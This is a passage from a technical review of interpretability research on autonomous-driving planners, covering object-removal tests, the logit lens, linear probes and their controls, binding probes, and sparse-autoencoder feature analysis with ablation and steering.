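In the language model, the curves stayed flat until about layer 15 of 36 and then separated. By the last layer, the change at the object's tokens was about 0.06 for buses (an angle of 20 degrees) and about 0.02 for trucks. It stayed close to zero for cars and bicycles. When a bus was removed, the average change over the whole image was larger than the change at the bus's own tokens. This suggests that information about a bus spreads well beyond the patches where it is visible. But the image generator may have altered pixels outside the bus, which would have a similar effect.

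At the last token, the change peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then fell to a median of 0.0002. Panda and colleagues conclude that most removals have very little effect there. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is approximately θ²/2, so 0.0002 corresponds to about 0.02 radians, or just over one degree.

The activation can change substantially even when the angle is this small. Transformer activations often contain a few very large numbers that hardly vary between inputs. Suppose one number is 100 in both activations, and the remaining numbers form two short vectors of length 1.4 at right angles to each other. The measured change for the whole activation is then only 0.0002, even though the short vectors have nothing in common.

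Panda and colleagues then measured two changes for each removal, the change at the last token and the change in the path's error, and divided the removals into four groups by whether each change was above or below its median.

| Group | Change at the last token | Change in the path's error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% |
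| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% |

Buses were mostly coupled (62.9 per cent), while the largest group for cars was transparent (36.2 per cent). The table mainly shows that removals that change the last token more also tend to change the path's error more. Dividing any two measurements at their medians produces four groups, so these groups need not reflect four different mechanisms, even though Panda and colleagues' name for them, "propagation regimes", suggests that they do. The first two groups must be about equal in size, as must the last two. If the measurements were unrelated, each group would contain 25 per cent. Shares of 33 and 17 per cent correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between two normally distributed quantities.

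The groups are also based on the change in the planned path's error, not on how far the path moves. Removing an object could shift the planned path from one side of the recorded path to the other and leave the error the same. The removal would then count as decoupled or transparent even though the object had a large effect on the path.

In the silent group, removing an object changed the path but hardly changed the last token. Panda and colleagues infer that the object's influence bypassed this token. This is plausible because the trajectory expert can also use the image tokens directly.

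The same design weakens their claim that the expert strongly amplifies small differences. They report that changes in the expert were on average 115 to 180 times as large as the change at the last token, and more than 1,000 times as large in a few scenes. But the expert also receives the changes at thousands of other tokens, and dividing by a change close to zero at the last token gives a large ratio. The ratio also depends on the measure. For small angles, the cosine measure grows with the square of the angle, so a change 100 times as large means an angle only about ten times as large. The expert may well amplify differences, but measuring this would require comparing all of its input with its output.

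### The logit lens

Panda and colleagues' last test used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *Interpreting GPT* (2020). A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the activation from its last layer by a large table of weights, with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early, to an activation h from an intermediate layer:

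p = softmax(W · norm(h))

W is the table, norm rescales the activation as the model would before its final step, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. If the activation for an image patch of a bus gives "bus" a high probability, the model already represents the object in a form close to the word.

Removing an object changed the probability of its label by only about 0.00001, which is partly why Panda and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1 has no word-like categories for objects. The size of the change alone doesn't show this, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, a uniform guess would give each entry a probability of about 0.000007, and an increase of 0.00001 would more than double it. The ratio of the probabilities before and after removal would be more informative than the difference. The changes also went in inconsistent directions, which is better evidence that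 the lens was not detecting object labels, at least at the positions and layers they tested.

But a planner can represent a bus without using the same direction in its activations as the word "bus". Training teaches the language model to predict text, not a word at each image patch, so the image tokens need not be in a format the lens can decode. Information about the object could also be in a different token. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2025) did find object information in the image tokens of general-purpose vision-language models.

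The explanations that Alpamayo models write are stronger evidence against Panda and colleagues' conclusion. Manalu and colleagues removed the object that the model had named as the reason for its decision, in 164 cases for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo 1.5. They used the inpainting tool that five people had rated best of three, which also removed shadows, reflections and glare. They discarded edits that left signs of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. In their new explanations, the models never described the removed object as still present.

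The model must have information about what an object is to name it when it is there and stop naming it when it is gone. The logit lens didn't find this information in the image tokens, but at some point the language model turned it into a word. In some cases the explanation changed but the planned path hardly did. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 first explained that it was moving right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, it explained that it was moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right.

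## Reading objects out of intermediate layers with probes

The logit lens can only detect information that a model stores in the same format as its words. A probe is more flexible because it learns the format from examples. Researchers freeze the planner's weights, record its activations for many scenes, and train a small model to predict from those activations something they already know about each scene, such as where the cars are or whether the plan will fail.

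### How a linear probe works

Suppose a planner has a bird's-eye-view grid, and we want to know whether the vector h for one cell contains information about whether a car is there. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Say h has only three numbers and training has produced w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a cell with h = (2, 0.5, −1), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the cell contains a car. If the first number in h falls to 0.4, the sum is −1.4 and the probability drops to 0.20.

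If a linear probe works well, the planner's next layer could probably use the information too, because that layer also starts with a weighted sum. A probe with more layers can find information in more complicated formats, but it may do much of the processing itself.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe. If 95 per cent of cells are empty, a probe that always answers "no car" is right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score,

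F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's "car" answers that are correct and R is the share of the actual cars that it finds. A probe that never answers "car" has an F1 of zero. With more than two possible answers, researchers can calculate F1 for each answer and take the average, called macro-F1. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Why a probe needs controls

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted words' parts of speech from a language model's activations. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy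 on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels and 71.2 per cent of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right, but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones. The second probe's high score on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence that the language model represents grammar.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points. The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

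*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the use of control tasks as the baseline. The best model for a control task only memorises, which makes the task unlike real language. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe could memorise, but not how much of its score on the real task came from memorising.

A probe could appear to detect cars by memorising where they usually are. Cars are more common straight ahead than in the far corners of a grid, so a probe that recognises which cell a vector comes from can guess well without any information about the current traffic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by giving each position in a chain of reasoning a fixed random label. Researchers could label grid cells the same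 way to measure how easily a probe recognises them.

A probe may also succeed because the planner's input already contains the answer. If a planner receives a car's position x and velocity v, a linear probe can calculate the car's position t seconds later from the input alone, as roughly x + vt. The control is to train the same probe on the raw input. This control is weak for camera images, because a linear probe can do little with raw pixels. A better control is to train the probe on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, whose random weights mix the pixels but preserve much of the information in them.

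Finally, researchers need to test the probe on whole drives, or more strictly a whole town, kept out of its training data. A camera records several frames per second, so if they choose test frames at random, most will have near-duplicates in the training set. The probe can then predict a parked van correctly because it has memorised that street.

Even a probe that passes all these controls doesn't show that the planner uses the information. Unlike sparse autoencoders, probes also require researchers to choose what to look for and label it.

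### Predicting where other vehicles will go

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to test whether driving models predict how other vehicles will move. It compares a model trained to imitate recorded drivers (behaviour cloning) with one trained by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). It also tests SMART, an existing model that jointly forecasts the movements of many vehicles.

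All of the models receive a list of vehicles and a description of the road instead of camera images. The first two are small, with 1.4 million and 1.2 million weights. Jeon and colleagues trained them on scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, leaving out those with traffic lights or overpasses because of the simulator's limits. To measure the effect of more data, they trained separate versions on 100 to 80,000 scenes, or up to 10,000 for reinforcement learning.

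The network keeps a vector of 128 numbers for each vehicle. The probe was trained to predict from this vector which of 64 cells the vehicle would be in one, two, three or four seconds later. The cells formed an 8 by 8 grid with the planner's own car in the middle, and each was 12.5 metres wide, the distance a car covers in a second at 45 km/h. The table shows how much higher the probe's macro-F1 was than that of a probe trained on the raw input.

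| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s ahead | Behaviour cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

With behaviour cloning, the gain at one second increased until 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, and the model's driving performance followed a similar pattern. The reinforcement learning model had a sizeable gain after 100 scenes, but by 10,000 its gain at four seconds had disappeared. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this model increasingly focuses on the near future, possibly because it receives only the current moment as input, while the behaviour cloning model receives five time steps. SMART's gain at one second was similar to behaviour cloning's, and it did not shrink at four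 seconds.

The gains also varied by type of movement. In the behaviour cloning model trained on 80,000 scenes, the probe's accuracy was higher than the raw-input probe's by 11.5 percentage points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones.

For behaviour cloning, macro-F1 was low for other vehicles, staying below 10, compared with over 50 for the planner's own car. This is partly because macro-F1 gives rarely occupied cells as much weight as common ones. But a vehicle's current cell often predicts its cell one second later, and a linear probe can compute the current cell from the vehicle's coordinates. The low scores may therefore mean that the raw input did not contain the coordinates in a form the probe could easily use, or that the probe was hard to train. In either case, the gain over raw input could overstate how much the network itself computed.

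The behaviour cloning model's late layer held less information about other vehicles but more about where its own car would be one second later. This fits the idea that a planner gradually replaces a description of the traffic with a plan, so a probe on the last layer could miss vehicles that influenced the plan earlier in the network.

### Whether the models keep track of the right vehicles

A planner doesn't need accurate forecasts for every vehicle, so Jeon and colleagues tested whether the probe's advantage over raw input was greater for vehicles that would be close to the planner's car one second later. After training on 100 scenes, the relationship was weak. With more data, the advantage became increasingly concentrated on vehicles that would be close. But among those vehicles, the network held information about ones moving away as well as ones approaching, so it had not learned to single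 out the vehicles most likely to cause a crash.

Jeon and colleagues then randomly removed vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The problem was smaller in models trained on more data. The researchers conclude that the models partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way, probably because few of the training scenes have only one vehicle. But other cars can also show where the road goes, so some of this dependence may be reasonable.

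They also examined the seconds before collisions. For each grid cell, they compared the probe's signal shortly before a crash with its average over whole episodes:

(w − a) / a

where w is the probability in the period before the crash and a is the average. Early recognition of danger would produce a strong signal near the car several seconds ahead. In the behaviour cloning model, the signal was weak and spread out until the last second, when it became concentrated around the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop even if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The reinforcement learning model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed much less often, so there were fewer cases to analyse.

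This result may exaggerate the problem because the sample includes only crashes, which leaves out any cases where the models recognised a dangerous vehicle in time and avoided it. Comparing the crashes with near misses would show whether recognition came later in the crashes. The signal may also have risen in the last second partly because a nearby vehicle's position is easier to predict.

### Correcting a mistaken prediction

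To find out whether the models use this information, Jeon and colleagues changed it. A trained probe has a set of weights for each cell, which is also a direction in the network's activations. Moving a vehicle's vector in that direction makes the probe more likely to predict that cell. They changed the vector g in an early layer to

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₛ

where wₛ is the direction for the chosen cell at forecast time s, |S| is the number of forecast times and α sets the strength of the change. They then ran the rest of the network and used a second probe, on a later layer, to decode where the planner's own car would go.

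One version of the test moved another vehicle's predicted path onto the planner's own to check whether the plan would change to avoid it. The other replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to check whether the plan improved. The table gives the number of successes.

| Model | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
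| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The behaviour cloning model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. In one failure, Jeon and colleagues moved the predicted position of the vehicle in front farther ahead, which should have let the planner's car go faster, but the decoded plan did not change.

These results are fairly good evidence that information about one vehicle affects the plan for another. The evidence would be stronger if Jeon and colleagues had reported how often random changes succeeded. They show a few examples in which they used a random cell instead of the correct one. In some, the plan hardly changed, while in others it became erratic. The number of corrected predictions is also small, and they measured changes in the decoded plan, not in how the simulated car drove, so the changes might not have prevented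 a crash.

A more basic limit of the study is that its models receive each vehicle as a separate entry in a list and reserve a vector for it. The probes can therefore show which information the models keep and use, but not whether a planner that starts from pixels would learn to separate vehicles.

### Probes on models that use cameras

Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues ran an early test on camera images in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). They trained a network to imitate CARLA's autopilot from about 50 hours of driving, with the camera image, speed and route command as input. They then froze the part that encodes this input and trained linear probes to predict affordances, which are facts about the scene that matter directly for driving. Three of these were yes-or-no questions about whether each of the following was within ten metres: a pedestrian in the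 car's lane, a vehicle in the lane, and a red light affecting the lane. The fourth was the angle between the car and its lane.

The probes were trained in one simulated town and tested in another. The table compares three versions of the encoder by F1 for the yes-or-no questions and by average error in degrees for the angle.

| Encoder's training | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Angle error in right turns |
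|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26 | 50 | 42 | 24.7 |
| Classifying photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 | 25.6 |
| Imitating the autopilot | 47 | 81 | 75 | 6.3 |

Probes reached an F1 of 50 on vehicles even with an untrained encoder, so probe scores need to be compared with this control. Training the encoder to drive added a lot of information about red lights and the car's angle, but for vehicles it was only slightly better than training it to classify photographs. The encoder also received the car's speed. A stationary car is often waiting at a light or behind another vehicle, so some of the probes' answers may have come from the speed.

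The driver's behaviour in the training data also affected the probe scores. Xiao and colleagues trained other encoders to infer the action taken between two successive frames. Probes on the encoder trained with 20 hours of the autopilot's driving scored 66 for vehicles and 73 for red lights, compared with 49 and 59 for the one trained with 20 hours of random driving. Learning to infer the actions of a driver who reacts to traffic evidently leads an encoder to represent that traffic better.

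These encoders represented facts about the road without labels for them in the first stage of training. But an affordance is a property of the whole scene. "There is a vehicle within ten metres" is true whether one van is that close or a van and two motorbikes are, so a probe can get it right even if the encoder merges them all into a single signal that a vehicle is near.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues used CARLA to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was facing. They trained linear probes on every layer of six small vision-language models, including one fine-tuned for driving, and tested the probes on images from a town that was not in the training data.

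The probes detected pedestrians at 5 to 20 metres almost perfectly from the middle or late layers of the vision encoder onwards, but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. They mostly failed to decode which way a pedestrian was facing, which matters for planning because a person facing the road is more likely to step into it.

The probes used an average over all the image tokens, which discards their locations. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with separate averages for the left and right parts of the image. This made it much easier to decode which side of the road a pedestrian was on. The first probes had missed information in the arrangement of the tokens, so a low score may reflect how researchers summarised the activations rather than a lack of information in them.

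Two further tests suggest that the probes did not depend only on CARLA's graphics. On 168 real images from nuScenes, probes trained only on CARLA detected pedestrians with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction could also remove a pedestrian from the model's description of a scene or change one traffic barrel into two, while the rest of the description stayed accurate. But these models were describing images, not planning paths. The model fine-tuned for driving showed much the same pattern as the others.

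### The speed of a particular vehicle

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) trained probes on the language model of Alpamayo 1.5, a camera-based planner. The model received five successive nuScenes frames with a green box around one vehicle and a question about that vehicle's speed. A linear probe used the activation at the last token to predict whether the vehicle was stopped, slow or faster than 18 km/h. The probe was trained on 6,000 examples from 547 scenes and tested on different scenes.

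The probe's macro-F1 was 60.7, compared with 33.3 for guessing and 41.1 for a probe on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. Alpamayo 1.5's answers to the question scored only 29.7. Its activations therefore held more information about the vehicle's speed than its answers did, which is another reason not to infer what a model represents from what it writes.

This does not show that Alpamayo 1.5 represents the marked vehicle as an object. Cars in the same traffic often move at similar speeds, so the probe could have estimated the vehicle's speed from that of the planner's own car. Winter and colleagues found signs of this in six other vision-language models. Probes recovered the marked vehicle's speed with a median score of 39.2 when the models were asked about that vehicle, and 52.5 when they were asked about the speed of the camera car. If the models had attached the speed information to the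 marked vehicle, one would expect the score to be higher when the question was about that vehicle.

Alpamayo 1.5 also learned partly from data derived from nuScenes, so its training data may have included some of the test scenes. Winter and colleagues left out the trajectory expert, so their results don't show whether the speed information reaches the planned path.

### Testing whether two patches belong to the same object

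None of these probes tests binding. Suppose a class probe correctly labels every image patch in a row of parked cars as "car". It would assign the same labels if the network represented the whole row as one long strip of car. To test whether the network separates the cars, a probe has to compare patches.

Li and colleagues did this with the same-object probe mentioned earlier. For patch vectors x and y, it computes

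p = σ((W₁x)·(W₂y) + b)

The tables W₁ and W₂ reduce each patch vector to a shorter one, and the probe multiplies the two short vectors. If each short vector were a single number, +1 for patches of the left car and −1 for patches of the right car, two patches of the same car would give a product of +1, and patches of different cars would give −1. The probe can therefore separate two identical cars as long as their vectors differ consistently.

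A probe that only adds the vectors cannot do this, however much data it is trained on. It gives each patch a score s and outputs "same" when s(x) + s(y) + b is positive. If it correctly outputs "same" for two patches of the left car and for two patches of the right car, then 2s(left) + b and 2s(right) + b are both positive. Their average, s(left) + s(right) + b, must also be positive, so the probe will wrongly output "same" for a patch of the left car and a patch of the right car.

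Li and colleagues also built a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe increasingly separated individual objects in the middle layers of DINOv2, but in later layers it began to treat all the red cars as the same. This is only one image, but it raises the possibility that a planner using the last layer of such a model receives less information about individual cars than the middle layers contained.

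Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2's features depend on this signal by shuffling the part of each patch vector that the probe used between patches. They then retrained a small network to outline individual objects from the altered vectors, and its score fell from 35.1 to 28.2 out of 100. When they instead gave all the patches of an object the same average signal, the score rose to 37.0. The shuffled part may also have contained other useful information, and they don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

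Singal checked whether the weakening of this signal with distance depends on the probe. The signal weakened with all three types of probe, so the effect seems real, but its size depends partly on which probe is used. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability of linking two patches fell by between 0.19 and 0.44 from near pairs to far ones, depending on the probe.

Singal also found that partly hidden objects were no harder to bind than fully visible ones of the same size, which is encouraging for road scenes. But in one set of photographs, the probe was 27.8 percentage points worse at separating small objects of the same class than small objects of different classes. This is a concern for road scenes because distant traffic consists largely of small objects of the same class.

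No one seems to have published a same-object probe of a camera-based planner. DrivoR would be a good candidate because it starts from DINOv2. Researchers could run the probe on DrivoR's patch tokens before and after it is trained to drive. They could test the probe using outlines of road users in drives it was not trained on, and compare only patches equally far apart so that it could not succeed just by linking neighbours. If the probe separated two adjacent cars more easily after the planner's training, that would be evidence that learning to drive encourages object-like representation.

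The same probe wouldn't work on DrivoR's 64 registers, because they don't correspond to particular patches. Researchers could instead use pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether the van turns while the cyclist waits or the cyclist turns while the van waits. A probe could tell the two scenes apart only if the registers preserved some information about which road user was turning.

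## Splitting activations into features without labels

A probe can only find things that researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, and researchers then try to work out what each feature means. They may find unexpected features, including some that match nothing a person would pick out on the road. Three studies applied this method to driving models between July and November 2026.

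### How a layer can hold more features than numbers

The obvious place to look for features is in the individual numbers of an activation, which researchers often call neurons. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a single neuron in a language model tends to encode many concepts at once. The usual explanation is superposition. A network stores each feature as a direction in the activation, and it can use more directions than the activation has numbers:

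x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. A later layer can read feature i by multiplying x by dᵢ:

dᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It would always be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but an activation of 384 numbers allows at most 384 such directions.

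Suppose an activation has just two numbers and the network uses it for three features, "car", "pedestrian" and "red light", with directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only "car" is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for "car" and −0.5 for the other two, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If "car" and "pedestrian" are both active, their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Longer activations make it much easier, because in an activation of 384 numbers, the dot product of two random directions is typically only about 0.05 in size.

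Superposition may be less of an obstacle in some parts of a network than in others. Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, considers the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the vectors that pass between layers. The driving studies mostly examine these between-layer vectors.

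### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most common design, the top-k autoencoder, has two steps:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c))

x̂ = Dz + e

The first step turns the activation x into a list z with one value per feature. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation by multiplying each column of D, which is a feature's direction, by that feature's value in z, then adding the results and the constant e. If the values before TopK are (3, 0.2, 1.5, −1) and k is 2, then z is (3, 0, 1.5, 0) and the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 1.5d₃ + e.

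Training adjusts W, D and the constants b, c and e to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. It uses no labels for what is in the scene. The autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, so it reconstructs activations best with directions that matter a lot in some scenes and are absent from most others. Researchers hope that these directions correspond to separate things in the world, but training does not guarantee it.

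Researchers also have to choose the number of features. With too few, the autoencoder merges different things into one feature, and with too many, it may split one thing across several features or memorise particular scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve autoencoders on GTRS, the planner that scores a large set of candidate paths. They preferred one with 256 features, partly because its features matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command most closely. This favours features about the planner's own car, so another autoencoder might have been better for finding other road users.

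### How features get names

To name a feature, researchers usually start with the examples that activate it most strongly. Large dictionaries have too many features to name by hand, so Peng and colleagues describe a method in which a language model compares examples where a feature is strong with examples where it is weak, and proposes a description. The model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other examples. Only the prediction step tests whether the feature is readable, because a description that fits the strongest examples may fail on the rest.

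Peng and colleagues review a comparison of classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the language model's activations, which is understandable because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers could not have specified beforehand. On this view, a researcher would train a probe on a planner's activations to check whether it encodes pedestrians, and train an SAE to find out what else it encodes.

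### Ablation and steering

Even an accurate name doesn't show that the planner uses the feature. To test this, researchers change the feature's value and run the rest of the network. Ablation sets the value to zero or to its average, while steering raises or lowers it by a chosen amount. Changing feature j from zⱼ to zⱼ′ gives the activation

x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Some researchers instead replace the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and change the feature there. The reconstruction is never perfect, so this alters the planner's behaviour even when no feature is changed. A fair test therefore compares the planner's behaviour under the edited reconstruction with its behaviour under the unedited one.

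*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) was an early use of steering in driving. They studied three models that forecast how road users will move, using past tracks and maps instead of camera images. To find a direction for speed, they subtracted the activations for slow road users from those for fast ones and reduced the differences to a single vector. Adding this vector to an activation changed the forecast, but the predicted movements were still feasible. Refining the vectors with an SAE made the forecasts change more nearly in proportion to the size of the edit. But they had chosen speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user in advance, so the experiment could not reveal other features.

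### Features for a car ahead in GTRS

The planner GTRS produces a vector for each candidate path just before scoring it. Motzkus and Bernhard split this vector into features, grouped the features that tend to be active together, and looked at the scenes that activated each group most. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads.

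The group for following traffic contains the features for a car ahead, which differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. In one scene, features 191 and 170 highlighted the same car at different moments. Feature 38 responded to a car ahead on one kind of road layout. GTRS therefore seems to represent a single car with several features, at least one of which also represents the car's surroundings. People can name these features, but the features don't correspond to individual cars.

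Motzkus and Bernhard based some of these names on maps of which pixels a feature depends on. They warn that the design of GTRS's image network can cause these maps to highlight the centre for reasons unrelated to the feature. A car ahead also usually appears in the centre, so the maps are weak evidence for these features in particular. They also don't report using the names to predict when the features would be active in new scenes.

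To find out what the features do, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each feature's influence on each of GTRS's scores:

influence = (∂f/∂z) × (z − z̄)

Here f is the score, z is the feature's value and z̄ is its average. The first factor measures how much the score changes when the feature changes slightly, and the second measures how far the feature's value in this scene is from its average. They then replaced the most influential features with their averages, one at a time, and measured how much the score actually changed.

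The features for a car ahead affected all of GTRS's scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS learned this from a correlation, since there is often a junction or a light nearby when a car is close ahead. If so, a delivery van stopped in the middle of a street could affect the traffic-light score even when there is no light. They calculated these effects from the ten scenes that activated each feature most, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary scenes.

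They also set features 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene. They picked 177 because it lowered several scores, and 59 and 71 because both were closely correlated with 177 and also influenced several scores. The table shows the effect on NAVSIM driving scores, where higher is better. The overall score is NAVSIM's extended version.

| Measure | Nothing ablated | Three features ablated |
|---|---|---|
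| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time gap | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited version also outscored the original planner, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. It improved mainly by driving more cautiously. It left the road less often and had fewer collisions, but covered less distance. The three features may have encouraged ambitious paths in general, in which case removing them would have much the same effect as setting the planner to take fewer risks.

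Motzkus and Bernhard don't state which scenes they used to choose the three features. If they used the same scenes to measure the score, the improvement is probably overstated. They also don't report the score after ablating three random features. This comparison matters because one of their larger autoencoders scored 0.552 with nothing ablated, so replacing GTRS's activations with an imperfect copy can itself improve its driving. The gain from the ablation was more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to have come entirely from this kind of chance improvement.

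The most effective edit in the study involved three features that nobody had managed to interpret. Motzkus and Bernhard found them by measuring their effects on the scores. An engineer could use the same method to improve a planner without understanding what was wrong with it.

### Route and speed features in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the single vector that SMTS uses to propose and score its paths. The vector has 384 numbers, and the autoencoder has 384 features, up to 24 of which can be active at once. If SMTS stores more than 384 features in superposition, the autoencoder has too few to represent each one separately.

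They first set aside features that were active in fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than 50 per cent of scenes, which left 258. They then linked any two features whose activity across scenes had a correlation of at least 0.35, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The first was most active when the car was stopped or moving slowly straight ahead, and the third when it was going straight at high speed. The other two were most active in slow left and right turns. A different clustering method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same clusters as before.

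Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active cluster and found that the cluster matched the route command 98.3 per cent of the time. But SMTS receives the route command as an input, so the result shows that the command is still easy to recover from the vector, which could be true even if the planner ignored the camera. The match was 99.8 per cent for going straight, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that the command was to go straight in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of scenes, so always guessing "straight" would also do quite well.

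The same applies to speed, which SMTS can derive from the car's past motion. The route command and past motion accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the features without any contribution from the image. The route command alone explained 26.1 per cent, past motion alone 24.0 per cent, and the combination of the two another 16.9 per cent. So it is unsurprising that the clearest clusters describe what the planner's own car is doing rather than what else is on the road.

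To find features that respond to the road, Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera image and kept the other inputs fixed. A vision-language model looked at 1,000 scenes and proposed a suitable change for 615 of them, which an image generator then carried out. The main analysis used four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Images |
|---|---|
| Green light turned red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Red light turned green | 95 |
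| Stop sign added | 46 |

In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a handful of features and made the planner stop instead of driving on. Some edits went wrong. In one image, the generator added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. A feature that changed in this image might have been responding to the missing cars. Comparing these edits with ones that shouldn't affect driving, such as changing a shop sign, would show how much the features respond to image editing in general.

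When Gagvani and colleagues steered the features that had responded most to a red light, a pedestrian or a stop sign, braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Whether that is clearly better than chance depends on how many features they tested. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points with 100 features and about 9 with 30. The correlation of 0.172 means a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking.

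Steering worked more reliably with features found by searching for their effects. In the 64 scenes where feature 137 was naturally most active, raising it consistently increased braking, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. Yet this feature belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, whose typical scenes involve slightly less braking than average. Someone who named the feature from those scenes would probably have guessed its effect wrong.

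This happened with other features too. Gagvani and colleagues compared the effect of steering each of 270 features with the correlation between that feature and the planner's output in unedited scenes. The two had the same sign for 56.7 per cent of features for braking and only 40.3 per cent for path curvature. The scenes in which a feature is typically active are evidently a poor guide to what the planner uses it for.

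They also improved SMTS by training a small network to correct the scores of the planner's 50 candidate paths using the features. This reduced the average path error by 3.44 per cent, compared with 2.74 per cent when the network received the original vector instead. The features contain no information that wasn't in the vector, so the advantage must come from their format. The average error was 1.40 metres, so the features reduced it by only about one centimetre more than the vector did.

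### Why a visual object may need several directions

A top-k autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength, which is not enough to describe a car that can turn, come closer or be half hidden behind a van. If the network encodes the car's heading θ as a point on a circle, it needs two directions, with strengths cos θ and sin θ. An autoencoder that can turn on only one feature at a time has to divide the circle among several features. With eight evenly spaced features, the encoded heading can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees. Someone inspecting the autoencoder would see eight features for cars facing different ways and might not realise that they all encode heading.

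Block-sparse features avoid this by grouping directions into blocks. The autoencoder turns a whole block on or off, and an active block with four directions contributes

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + a₄d₄

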